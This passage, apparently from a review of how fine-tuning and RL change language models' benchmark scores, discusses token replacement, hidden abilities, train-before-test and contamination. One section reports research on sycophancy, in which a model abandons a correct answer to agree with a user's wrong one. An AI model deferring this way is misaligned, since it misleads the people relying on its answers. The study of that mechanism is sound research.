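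Zhang and colleagues asked how much of such a gain comes from the opening. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a version they had trained from it with GRPO (the RL model), and the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. Both models processed the same text at every step. The base model sampled each token as usual unless the two models' most probable next tokens differed, in which case the program inserted the RL model's token. This happened at about 4% of positions.

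| What the base model received | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.00 | 30.00 |
| "Alright" as its first word | 13.23 | 35.00 |
| "Alright", then its own top token at each disagreement | 14.74 | 36.67 |
| The RL model's token at each disagreement | 18.44 | 43.33 |
| "Wait", inserted by a fixed rule | 4.48 | 20.83 |
| For comparison: the RL model alone | 19.32 | 40.00 |

The replacements recovered 8.44 of the 9.32 points that RL had added, or 90.5%, with a 95% interval from 77.0% to 108.6%. "Alright", the first replacement in every response, recovered 35% on its own. That figure is rough because the base model's score varied by about 2 points between runs.

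Most of the benefit came from the later choices, which were hard to imitate. In a sample of successful responses, three-quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording. Very few were words such as "Wait", which people associate with reasoning models. Inserting such words by rule did serious harm, presumably because a pause helps only where there is something to check.

The mixed responses were also more varied than the RL model's. With 256 attempts, the method solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the RL model and 61.6% for the base model, though the lead over the base model could be due to chance. This is relevant to the dispute over RLVR and pass@k because it suggests that the gains from RL don't have to come with a loss of diversity. But each attempt takes more compute because two models run at every step.

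### Why one opening was enough in one study and not in the other

Wang and colleagues recovered the whole RL gain on MATH-500 with a generic opening, while Zhang and colleagues recovered about a third on AIME. Part of the difference is probably that AIME is harder. By the same recovery measure, Wang and colleagues' opening gives Olmo all of the RL gain on MATH-500 but only 49% on AIME 2024 and 60% on AIME 2025.

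Difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-14B's cue recovered essentially all of the gain on both years of AIME. The RL version of that model was trained for 300 steps on MATH, whose problems are mostly easier than AIME's, and it may have learned little beyond a better way to begin. Zhang and colleagues trained on a harder set of problems and kept a checkpoint from step 460. They also took "Alright" from the RL model's usual openings, whereas Wang and colleagues' search picked "To determine" for the same base model. Nobody has yet run both experiments on one pair of models, so these explanations remain guesses.

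The two results also support different conclusions about the base checkpoint. Choosing one of 20 openings for a whole benchmark takes less than five bits of information, none of it about any particular problem. In the terms of Vergara-Browne and colleagues, the cue is a program a few bytes long, and the model still solves the problems with its own weights. Token replacement inserts about 250 tokens into an average AIME response, and a trained model chooses each one based on the problem and the work so far. A chess player who gets a stronger player's advice on one move in 25 may win many more games, but those wins don't show how well the player does alone. Similarly, the 18.44% shows where RL's contribution lies, but it isn't a score for the base checkpoint.

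### Searching for a cue without inflating the score

The gap between 42% and 78% shows how badly a default score can understate a base checkpoint's ability. Searching for better openings can also overstate it if the tester chooses the opening by its score on the test itself. Suppose a model has a 12% chance of solving each of 30 AIME problems, whichever of 20 openings is used. If the tester tries each opening once on the full set, there is a 71% chance that at least one will solve seven or more problems. Reporting only that opening's score would give at least 23%, nearly double the true rate.

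Wang and colleagues avoided this by searching on separate training problems, without using the answers, and then averaging 32 attempts per test problem. They lost little accuracy this way, since the best of 500 openings they later tried on MATH-500 itself scored only 1.1 points above the one they had chosen. An automated search that used the training answers found longer instructions that worked less well, raising Olmo to 67.0%, though the team ran it only once per model.

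The search for effective opening words needs to be repeated on the tuned model. Olmo's RL version scored 60.5% on GSM8K with the prompt from its training and 6.3% with another common prompt. Adding "Okay" after a paragraph break raised the second score to 71.7%. A tester who searched for a cue only on the base checkpoint, then ran the RL model with the second prompt alone, would have concluded that RL had severely damaged the model's arithmetic.

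## Experiments that fine-tune one checkpoint in different ways

Outsiders rarely know which part of a developer's fine-tuning caused a released model to score differently from its base checkpoint. Researchers who do the fine-tuning themselves can start several runs from one checkpoint and vary only one thing, such as the data or the training method. If the results differ by more than chance, that variation is the cause. Researchers have used this design to find cases where fine-tuning hid an ability and cases where it exaggerated one.

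### How fine-tuning can cover an ability

The standard demonstration of hidden capability uses toy models, because their makers know exactly what each one has learned. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on strings from an artificial grammar. One task was to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one setup, 99.9% of the counting examples were about "a" and 0.1% were about "b". They then fine-tuned the model to count "b", using strings in which "b" always occurred once more than "a". The model could therefore answer every fine-tuning example correctly by counting "a" and adding one.

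The model seems to have relied on a pattern in its fine-tuning data, because it then counted "b" correctly only in strings that followed that pattern. It also failed when asked to count "a", but a linear probe could still read the number of "a"s from its internal states. Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored its ability to count "a" and made it worse at counting "b". Jain and colleagues use the term "wrapper" for the small change that fine-tuning adds.

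They also retrained the model on its original task, which they call reverse fine-tuning. After about 3,000 steps, it could count "a" perfectly again. A comparison model that had learned to count "b" but never "a" needed about 4,500 steps, and succeeded only at the higher of two learning rates. The old ability therefore gave a moderate head start. When pretraining had included many examples about "b", 100 to 1,000 steps were enough.

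Fine-tuning hides the earlier capability least when the learning rate is low. At a hundredth of the average pretraining learning rate, a probe could still easily read the count the model was pretrained to compute from its internal states. At a tenth, the probe sometimes recovered less of it. Learning rates in real supervised fine-tuning can fall between the two, as OLMo 2's did.

The team repeated the experiment with small language models that write children's stories. They pretrained the models on stories with features such as plot twists, then fine-tuned them to stop writing twists. One of these models put a twist in 12% of its stories, the same share as a control model that had seen no twists in pretraining. After 30 steps of training to write twists, the share rose to 56% for the fine-tuned model and 31% for the control. Nearly all the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/16, so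 each may be based on only 16 stories, and the gap between 56% and 31% could easily be chance. The training loss is better evidence, because within 30 to 300 steps the fine-tuned models reached a loss that the control models never reached.

Any model will learn a simple skill with enough training, so quick relearning is evidence of a hidden ability only if a control model that never had the ability learns more slowly.

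### Sycophancy before and after tuning

Evidence from larger models is less direct. In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads responsible when a model answers a question correctly on its own but gets it wrong after the user states a wrong answer. An attention head is a component that moves information from one position in the text to another, and Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them.

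The team ran the tuned model on each question with and without the user's opinion. They then took one head's output from the run without the opinion, put it into the run with it, and scored how far this moved the model back towards its original answer, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Some heads in the first half of the network carried the opinion, while others in the second half retrieved the answer. Replacing the outputs of the top four opinion heads cut the share of sycophantic answers from 100% to 13.5%.

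Most of these heads already do the same job in the base checkpoint. Seven of the ten strongest opinion heads and nine of the ten strongest answer heads were the same in both versions. The tuned model's ten strongest opinion heads had an average effect of 0.116 in that model and 0.051 in the base checkpoint. For the answer heads, the averages were 0.118 and 0.117. Meta's post-training seems to have strengthened an existing pathway for opinions and barely changed answer retrieval, which fits the idea that tuning makes small changes to what pretraining built.

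The size of the increase is uncertain. Picking the heads that are strongest in the tuned model biases the comparison in that model's favour, and a line fitted through all the early heads had a slope of only 1.33. The team also kept the tuned model's chat template, though it gave both versions the same wording ("The answer is (B)."). Because the team tested each version only on questions where it deferred to the user, the effects don't measure how often either one is sycophantic. A tester who had found these heads in the base checkpoint could have warned that the tuned model might defer to users, but could not have predicted how often.

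### Training on responses without instructions

In *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, An, Kim and Kim (2024) asked how much of instruction following SFT has to teach. Their method, Response Tuning, deletes every instruction from ordinary SFT data and trains the model on a marker that opens the assistant's turn, followed by a response. No training example shows which response goes with which request. At test time, the model gets the request as usual.

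Human raters judged Llama 3.1 8B's responses to 805 requests before and after fine-tuning. They found 95% of the untuned checkpoint's responses unacceptable. After Response Tuning, between 79% and 91% of responses received the top grade, depending on which of three datasets was used, compared with 91% to 97% after ordinary SFT on the same datasets.

An and colleagues also mixed in refusals of unsafe requests, again without the requests. The resulting models refused unsafe requests almost as often as models trained on both the requests and the refusals, although they needed more examples to do so. The refusals mentioned the safety policy they were based on, which presumably helped the model match them to the right requests.

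Since fine-tuning never paired a request with a response, the model must have learned how responses relate to requests in pretraining. It could have learned this from question-and-answer threads on the web, or from instruction data the developer had added to the pretraining mix. The experiment can't separate these sources, so it doesn't show that ordinary web text is enough to teach it.

Untuned Llama 3.1 8B had the highest benchmark scores of the three checkpoints, even though raters rejected it 95% of the time. It averaged 59.9% over six benchmarks, compared with 56.2% after ordinary SFT on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 examples written mostly by GPT-4, and 54.1% after Response Tuning on the same set. On GSM8K, with eight solved examples in the prompt, the scores were 55.7%, 51.0% and 43.6%, in the same order. The team trained for ten passes over the data, far more than the usual one or two,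 which may explain some of the decline. Still, someone who saw only the human ratings would have concluded that the base checkpoint could do almost nothing.

### Random changes to the weights

If pretrained abilities are this easy to elicit, even random changes to the weights might elicit some of them. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) tested this by adding different random noise to the weights of up to 5,000 copies of a model. They scored each copy on a small set of problems and kept the best 50, which then voted on the answer to each new problem.

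For a model with weights $\theta$ and score $s(\theta)$, Gan and Isola define the density of useful changes as

$$\delta(m) = P\big(s(\theta+\epsilon) \ge s(\theta) + m\big),$$

the chance that random noise $\epsilon$ raises the score by at least $m$. In the Qwen2.5 family, this density increased with model size. Copies that did well on one task often did badly on others. Gan and Isola conclude that a large pretrained model sits in a "thicket" of specialists, each a small step away in the space of possible weights.

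In one of the larger gains, the tuned Llama 3.1 8B went from 10.8% to 63.6% on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. Better formatting explains part of such gains. On GSM8K, Gan and Isola's method brought the tuned Qwen2.5-3B to 86.7%. By their analysis, 19.0 points of that score came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted incorrectly, and 12.3 points came from problems it had got wrong. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% under the strict grader, but another table in the paper gives its score as 79.8%.

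In October 2026, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then obtained similar ones without changing any weights. They gave each copy of the model a random bonus or penalty for every token in the vocabulary and kept it fixed for all problems. If the model gives token $v$ a probability $p(v)$, copy $i$ uses probabilities proportional to

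$$p(v)\, e^{\sigma \epsilon_{i,v}},$$

where $\epsilon_{i,v}$ is a random number and $\sigma$ sets its influence. The copies have different favourite words but identical weights, so none of them can be a specialist in Gan and Isola's sense. The selection and the vote work as before. The table gives percent accuracy for the tuned Olmo 3 7B, with 50 votes in each of the last three columns.

| Test | Original model, one answer | Copies with noisy weights | Copies with token bonuses | Ordinary samples, no selection |
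|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 91.7 | 90.7 | 92.1 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.8 | 91.9 | 89.4 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 80.7 | 81.3 | 77.7 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 38.0 | 48.3 | 52.5 | 49.8 |
| MBPP (programming) | 64.3 | 76.1 | 73.2 | 74.4 |
| USPTO (chemical reactions) | 28.6 | 42.6 | 42.7 | 36.3 |

For this model, a plain vote over ordinary samples produces most of the improvement. Selecting good copies matters more for weaker models, whose samples are often wrong. On the chemistry test, the token bonuses helped partly by making the model choose the most common type of reaction more often, which doesn't reflect chemical knowledge.

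Dufour and colleagues don't rule out that specialists exist near the pretrained weights, but their results remove the main reason to believe in them. Gan and Isola's measure of specialisation is also weak evidence, because it is one minus the average correlation between the copies' rankings on different tasks, which would also be high if the rankings were mostly noise. Both studies relied largely on tuned models, although Gan and Isola report a substantial gain for the base version of Olmo 3 7B. The remaining lesson for scoring base models is that comparing fifty votes with a single answer will make almost any method look as if it had uncovered a hidden ability.

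### Imitating ChatGPT

In 2023, several open projects fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on ChatGPT's answers and announced that the result was nearly as good as ChatGPT. In the best-known experiment on exaggeration, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) built such models using up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output on many subjects. Crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts and rated about 70% of them as equal or better.

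The team then tested factual knowledge with Natural Questions, a set of questions about the kind of facts found in Wikipedia. They also trained a second set of models on 6,000 short questions and answers that ChatGPT wrote in the style of that test.

| Model | Base checkpoint | Tuned on broad conversations | Tuned on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

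ChatGPT scored 31. The models that had impressed the raters showed no more knowledge than their base checkpoints on this measure, and apparently less. Training on more imitation data made their style more like ChatGPT's but did not improve their knowledge. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base LLaMA did so 13% of the time and the most heavily trained imitation model 81%. Scores on MMLU and programming stayed flat or fell as the training data grew, but rose with a larger base model.

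The ratings exaggerated what the models had learned, much as GPT-4o did when it preferred the less accurate model in the GSM8K comparison by Raghavendra and colleagues. The Natural Questions scores can also mislead, because an answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected words exactly, so a chatty reply can fail even when it contains the right fact. That may explain some of the drop after broad tuning and some of the gain after narrow tuning. The 6,000 questions used for narrow tuning probably contained few of the facts in the test, but they could easily have taught the models to answer in a few words.

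### Teaching facts the base model lacks

Gudibande and colleagues also warn that a model trained to copy a better-informed one may learn to guess, because the answers it copies contain facts it never learned. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) tests this by varying how many of the training questions have answers that the model doesn't already know. The model learned those examples much more slowly than the ones that matched what it already knew. As it eventually learned them, its tendency to give false answers rose linearly.

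A later paper, *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), cites a possible mechanism. After a model learns a new fact, the name in the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. The paper also points out that earlier studies mixed several types of knowledge in their training data, which makes it hard to tell which type causes the hallucinations.

A tuned model can therefore get wrong a fact that its base checkpoint would have got right. The slow learning suggests that stopping fine-tuning early would avoid much of the harm, and that when SFT quickly raises a factual score, the model is probably making better use of facts it already had.

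### Fine-tuning weak checkpoints to foresee stronger ones

When every available base model scores at chance on a task, the scores can't be used to predict when the ability will emerge. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to predict this using fine-tuning.

They fine-tuned partly pretrained checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model family, on the task they wanted to predict. After fine-tuning, accuracy began to rise at weaker checkpoints than it did with a few-shot prompt, and more fine-tuning data moved the starting point to weaker checkpoints still. The team describes accuracy as flat until the pretraining loss $L$ falls below a threshold $E$, and rising in a straight line after that:

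$$\text{accuracy} = A\,\max(E - L,\, 0) + B, \qquad E = k\,(\ln D)^{\alpha} + C.$$

Here $D$ is the number of fine-tuning examples and the other letters are fitted constants. To predict when a base model will start to score above chance without fine-tuning, they set $D$ to the number of examples in the few-shot prompt.

They tested this on four benchmarks, including GSM8K and MMLU, where the true threshold was known because larger open models had already passed it. The predicted threshold was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four. In some cases, the models used for the prediction were trained with only a quarter of the compute at which the ability appeared. That gives useful but short notice, given how quickly developers increase compute.

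The method works because a base model that scores at chance can still have a capability that a few hundred training examples bring out. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from that existing capability and how much from what the examples teach. MMLU has no training set, so the team trained on its test questions and measured accuracy on its validation questions. The models may have become better at choosing among lettered options as well as at using what they already knew.

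### Training at many points of pretraining

More pretraining usually raises a base model's score, but it doesn't always make the model a better starting point for fine-tuning. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports "catastrophic overtraining" in several models of different sizes and designs, meaning that pretraining beyond some point makes a model adapt worse. The paper's theoretical analysis implies that the effect is most severe when the fine-tuning task differs greatly from the pretraining task. In that case, limiting how far the weights move may not prevent the effect. It is still unknown which features of pretraining cause it.

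The paper also found that heavily pretrained models are fragile under simple changes to their weights. Gan and Isola found that useful random changes are more common around stronger models. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings could be true, because Gan and Isola mostly compared models of different sizes, whereas overtraining concerns how much text a model is trained on.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, varied the fine-tuning method as well as the checkpoint. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, about a fifth of them mathematics, and saved checkpoints along the way. They then fine-tuned each checkpoint on the same mathematics problems in three ways: reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RL), supervised fine-tuning (SFT), and SFT followed by RL. They tested the base checkpoints with eight solved examples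 in the prompt and the fine-tuned models with none.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised the share of GSM8K problems solved on the first attempt from about 2% to about 18%. If the base checkpoint's 2% success rate held for every problem, a group of eight attempts would contain at least one success about 15% of the time, so RL would still have some successes to learn from. From 10 billion tokens on, RL alone did as well as SFT followed by RL when SFT used one solution per problem.

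The early figures somewhat overstate how well RL works, because between 4 and 10 billion tokens it failed completely with some random seeds, and the published curves leave those runs out. RL can reach 18% from that checkpoint, but a developer should not expect that from a single run.

Base scores and scores after RL rose together, both on GSM8K and on the harder MATH problems. But a higher base score didn't mean a larger gain. A 4-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text started with higher MATH scores and ended higher, but RL improved it no more than it had improved the small model. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning text to the small model's pretraining substantially increased the gain from RL.

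The training method also affected abilities unrelated to mathematics. On six general benchmarks, SFT lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged. The runs started from the same checkpoints and used the same problems, so the difference must come from the method, including the written solutions that only SFT uses. When the team averaged every SFT update with an RL update, the general scores stayed about the same, which suggests that the solutions alone don't cause the drop. Nobody has tested whether SFT erased these abilities or only suppressed them. Reverse fine-tuning with a suitable control could determine which.

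Bansal and colleagues also argue that the narrowing other researchers blame on RL comes from the SFT before it, but their data don't fully support this. RL run directly on a base checkpoint raised both pass@1 and pass@32, whereas RL after SFT raised pass@1 and slightly lowered pass@32. However, Yue and colleagues saw narrowing even after running RL directly on base checkpoints, often only beyond 32 attempts, where pass@32 could not detect it.

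### When a base score predicts the tuned result

A base score is most useful for ordering checkpoints that are far apart and will all be fine-tuned the same way. Bansal and colleagues' checkpoints met both conditions, and some had been trained on more than ten times as much text as others. The models that Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned on identical data also kept their order. But Luan and colleagues found that even a carefully designed base score poorly predicted which of 16 similar checkpoints would perform best after fine-tuning.

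The prediction also depends on what the fine-tuning data contain. LLaMA 13B scored 20 on Natural Questions before tuning and either 15 or 27 afterwards, depending on the data, so no score measured on the base checkpoint could have predicted both results. The training method matters too, since SFT and RL left the same checkpoint several points apart on the general benchmarks. Anyone who forecasts a tuned score from a base score is therefore also making assumptions about the fine-tuning data and method.

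A base score near the bottom of the scale predicts almost nothing, since two checkpoints that both score at chance with a few-shot prompt may respond very differently to a few hundred training examples. For RL, pass@k is better than pass@1 for predicting failure because it can show whether the model ever produces a correct answer to reinforce. Even then, Bansal and colleagues' failed seeds show that a checkpoint near the limit may improve in one run and not in another.

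When the choice between checkpoints is close, a short trial of the planned fine-tuning on each one is better evidence than any base score. The trial should use several seeds and include at least one test that doesn't resemble the fine-tuning data.

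## Comparing models that saw different training data

A short trial of the planned fine-tuning works well for a developer choosing among its own checkpoints. Comparing base checkpoints from two makers is harder, because the makers may have trained on very different data and published little about it. Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models, widely used in 2023 and 2024, listed pretrained models separately from tuned ones to keep comparisons fair. But two models that have had no post-training can still differ in how well pretraining prepared them for a test. Olmo 3's mid-training, for example, included imitations of MATH problems, and a base checkpoint without such practice starts the same test at a disadvantage.

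Training data can raise a score if it contains the test's own questions or answers (contamination) or material of the same kind, such as other multiple-choice questions (test-task training). Most developers regard contamination as a fault, though it is hard to avoid when collecting text from the web. Test-task training is legitimate and often deliberate, and deleting copies of the test questions does not remove it.

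### The apparent lead of newer base models

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) measured how much training on the test task distorts comparisons between models. They scored 56 base models on MMLU and GSM8K, with five solved examples in the prompt. The models dated from 2021 to mid-2024 and had 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The researchers classed models trained after November 2023 as newer. Around that time, developers began to report including instruction data in pretraining, rewriting text as questions and answers, and choosing data mixes by their effect on benchmark scores.

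A newer model may score higher simply because its maker spent more computing power on it. To allow for this, the team estimated each model's pretraining compute $C$ as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. They then fitted

$$A = r + \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + \varepsilon,$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $r$ is the score from guessing, $c_e$ is the point at which scores begin to rise with compute, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

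The team then fine-tuned all the models on the same data and tested them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems with solutions for GSM8K. The newer models' lead disappeared on both tests because the older models gained far more from the training, with some going from chance to well above it.

The training settings might have suited the older models better. To check this on MMLU, the team gave each newer model the best of five learning rates and kept the older ones on their original settings, but the newer models still led by only half a point. The team also fine-tuned one copy of each larger old model and left a second copy unchanged. The tuned copies led the unchanged ones by slightly more than newer models had led older ones, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed that lead too.

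The newer models led on MMLU when the prompt listed the options with letters. They also led on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, once the team had rewritten those tests in the same format. With full-text scoring, their lead was small and not significant on any of the three. If the newer models had memorised the answers or knew more, they should have kept their lead under full-text scoring. Most of their advantage on MMLU therefore came from skill with lettered options, a skill that Gu and colleagues had seen appear partway through pretraining.

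The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on six hundred thousand worked problems teaches both the format of test questions and mathematics itself. The equal scores afterwards show that about 200 million tokens, a tiny amount compared with pretraining, were enough for the older models to catch up with the newer ones. The newer models may still have had more mathematical skill before this training.

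On harder tests, the same fine-tuning removed less of the newer models' lead. The lead shrank by 19% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and by 33% on the most difficult MATH problems, and it remained significant on both. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning data suited these tests less well. They have some evidence for this on MMLU-Pro, where the remaining lead was no longer significant when they cut the questions down to four options. For the MATH problems, it is also possible that the newer models are better.

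The adjustment changed the models' ranking as well as the gaps between them. On GSM8K, the 56 models moved an average of 7.7 places, and one moved 21. Before the adjustment, every Pythia model scored at chance on both benchmarks, and Qwen 1.5 looked far better. Pythia's training text probably contained few test-like questions, while Qwen 1.5's maker had included instruction data in pretraining. After the adjustment, the scores of Pythia, Qwen 1.5 and Llama 2 followed nearly the same line when plotted against compute.

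Newer models could still be better in absolute terms, because this comparison holds compute fixed. Llama 3 8B scored about as well as Llama 2 70B. The two took similar compute to train, but Llama 2 70B has almost nine times as many parameters, so it costs much more to run.

### How two models can change places

Suppose that two invented base models take a test of four-option questions. The maker of model X mixed many multiple-choice questions into its pretraining data, while model Y read mostly ordinary prose. Let $k$ be the share of answers a model knows and $f$ the share of those that it can turn into the right letter. On all other questions it guesses, so its expected score is

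$$s = kf + 0.25\,(1 - kf).$$

| Model | Answers known ($k$) | Turned into the right letter ($f$) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, as released | 50% | 96% | 61% |
| Y, as released | 60% | 40% | 43% |
| X, after equal training | 50% | 100% | 62.5% |
| Y, after equal training | 60% | 100% | 70% |

X leads by 18 points before the training and trails by 7.5 after it. Anyone using the base scores to choose a model to fine-tune on a similar task would have picked the wrong one.

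The new order still doesn't prove that Y started with more knowledge. Y could have stored only 48% of the answers and been able to turn half of them into the right letter, and its first score would also have been 43%. If the training then added enough facts to reach 60%, its second score would also have been 70%. In that version, Y started with slightly less knowledge than X and learned faster. Both versions produce the same scores, so the scores show which model is better after this training, but not how much knowledge either one had beforehand.

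### Training every model before testing it

Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, turned the adjustment into a general procedure and applied it to 61 models, both base and tuned, on 24 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it works as follows:

1. The tester takes the benchmark's own training set, which must have at least 1,000 examples, and uses no more than 50,000 of them.
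2. The tester fine-tunes each model for five passes over these examples, separately at three learning rates. To save memory, this training adjusts a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.
3. The tester keeps the version that does best on a separate validation set.
4. That version answers the test questions without any examples in the prompt, and the tester ranks the models by score.

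To test whether different benchmarks would then rank the models alike, the team used Kendall's rank correlation, $\tau$, which Luan and colleagues also used for base and tuned scores. Averaged over all pairs of benchmarks, $\tau$ was 0.52 for the models as released and 0.76 after the team trained them. This means that two benchmarks put, on average, 76% of model pairs in the same order before training and 88% after it. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. For GSM8K and MathQA, two mathematics tests, $\tau$ rose from 0.55 to 0.84. Putting five solved examples in the prompt instead of training the models raised the average $\tau$ only to 0.61.

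The choice of benchmarks favours the method a little, because the team dropped five on which more than a fifth of the models failed to improve with training. A more serious limit is that the 61 models range from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, so much of the agreement between benchmarks comes from large models beating small ones, which most people would expect anyway. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, training the models before testing raised $\tau$ only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of the pairs in opposite orders. Among those with 9 to 10 billion, it rose from 0.15 to 0.43. Zhang and colleagues expected lower agreement within these groups, since the models' pretraining compute explains most of the differences in the full set. But someone choosing a base model usually compares models of similar size, and for those models the ranking on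 one benchmark is still a poor predictor of the ranking on another.

The method also takes a lot of computing time. In the earlier study of 56 models, fine-tuning took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, while all the testing took about 400. Zhang and colleagues reply that a tester can use fewer benchmarks once the benchmarks' rankings of models agree. But many benchmarks have no training set, and some commercial providers make their models hard for customers to fine-tune.

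Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential and does not replace testing the model as released. It measures capability in the sense used earlier, what a model could do after a little training, though here that training can use up to 50,000 examples. Because the score comes from the further-trained model, it is useful to a company that plans to adapt a model to its own task, but it is weak evidence of how well the original checkpoint will respond to prompts.

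Training every model first might also change how developers behave. *Leaderboard Incentives* (2026) treats a leaderboard as a game between developers who can each spend effort preparing for the test. It proves that current benchmarks lead to games with no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player could do better by changing only its own strategy. If the tester tunes every model before scoring it, the game has exactly one equilibrium under what the paper calls mild conditions, and that equilibrium ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof is about a mathematical model of developers, so its value depends on whether real developers meet those conditions.

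### Reinforcement learning on the test questions

Giving every model the same training is fair only if the training data suits the test. For reasoning tests, the result can depend heavily on which data the tester picks. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (March 2026), Wang and Heckel fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on 1,000 examples from each of four public reasoning datasets, and its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset.

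Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no labelled data. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer, which teaches it the format. It then makes 32 attempts at each test question and is rewarded for those that match the most common answer. Training never uses the correct answers to the test questions.

Both stages can be necessary. Wang and Heckel tried the second stage alone on Qwen2.5-1.5B, using a clinical diagnosis test that has no training set. The model learned to answer "appendicitis" in 99.93% of its responses, because the second stage trains for agreement among responses and identical answers always agree. This reliance on agreement also makes the method unsuitable for writing code, where two correct programs may look different.

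The method raised the rank correlation between GSM8K and MathQA from 0.58 to 0.91. It was also faster than supervised fine-tuning (SFT), taking 6.6 times as long as testing the model directly for Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K, compared with about 32 times for SFT. Changing the single labelled example moved the MATH-500 score by less than a point. This overstates how much steadier the method is than SFT, because swapping one example is a far smaller change than swapping a whole dataset.

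Training on the test questions could have let the models adapt to those particular questions. Wang and Heckel therefore trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

Wang and Heckel also compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published scores, the fine-tuned versions led by 27 points on average. After the two-stage training, the gap almost disappeared, although models distilled from DeepSeek R1 stayed ahead. The same training raised a version of Llama 3.2 3B from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500. A model built from it with reinforcement learning had led by 49 points in published scores, but now led by less than 6. Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task.

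A starting score of 0.6% looks more like a failure of format than of mathematics. But the levelling step is itself reinforcement learning, with hundreds of training steps on mathematics problems. If reinforcement learning improves reasoning, giving it to the base model would also close the gap, just as a drug trial would find no difference if everyone in the control group received the drug. The result shows that a base model can catch up quickly, but not that it had the ability before the training started. The main comparison also relies on Qwen2.5-Math, whose scores on these tests are unusually hard to interpret.

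### Looking for test material in training data

If training data were public, a tester could search it for the test. Li and Flanigan made an early attempt in *Task Contamination* (2024, first released in 2023), using the fine-tuning data of Alpaca and Vicuna. They searched it for instructions typical of 16 classification tasks, read the matches and counted how many were examples of each task. Alpaca is Meta's LLaMA fine-tuned on responses from OpenAI's davinci-003, and Vicuna is LLaMA fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations.

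The fine-tuning data for Vicuna and Alpaca contained very few examples of the test tasks. Vicuna's had 33 that matched RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and Alpaca's had eight that matched SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive. Still, in all five cases where a model's data held more than one example of a task, the model beat LLaMA on it, by 10 points on average. In the 18 cases where no examples were found, the fine-tuned model did better only four times. There were exceptions in both directions, such as a 24-point gain for Alpaca on a task with no examples. Five cases is also a small sample, and three of them involve tasks similar to RTE. The pattern fits the idea that a handful of examples can be enough to teach a task's format.

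Failing to find a dataset's examples in the training data is weak evidence that the model never saw them, because they may appear there in different wording or a different file format. For most models, nobody outside the company can search the training data at all. Li and Flanigan also compared release dates, which doesn't require access to the data. They ran 12 models on the 16 datasets and checked whether each model beat the simple rule of always giving the most common label. The models beat it significantly more often on datasets released before the models' training data was collected. Models fine-tuned for each task did about equally well on old and new datasets, which suggests that the newer ones weren't harder.

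A dataset's release date can also mislead about whether a model saw the data in training. GPT-3 models did suspiciously well on FOMC, a dataset about central-bank statements that came out after their training data ended. Its creators had tested it on GPT-3 models before publishing it, and Li and Flanigan suggest that OpenAI may have used those queries in later training.

### The Qwen2.5 case

A model's output can sometimes provide evidence that its training data included a benchmark. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models only the first part of a benchmark question and checked whether they completed it word for word. One MATH-500 question begins "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". Given only those words, Qwen2.5-7B continued with "it true that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power?" and then solved the problem correctly, answering 7. Llama 3.1 8B made up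 a different question about divisors.

The table shows how often each model, given the first 60% of a question, reproduced the rest exactly. The models generated the most probable token at each step, and no chat template was used.

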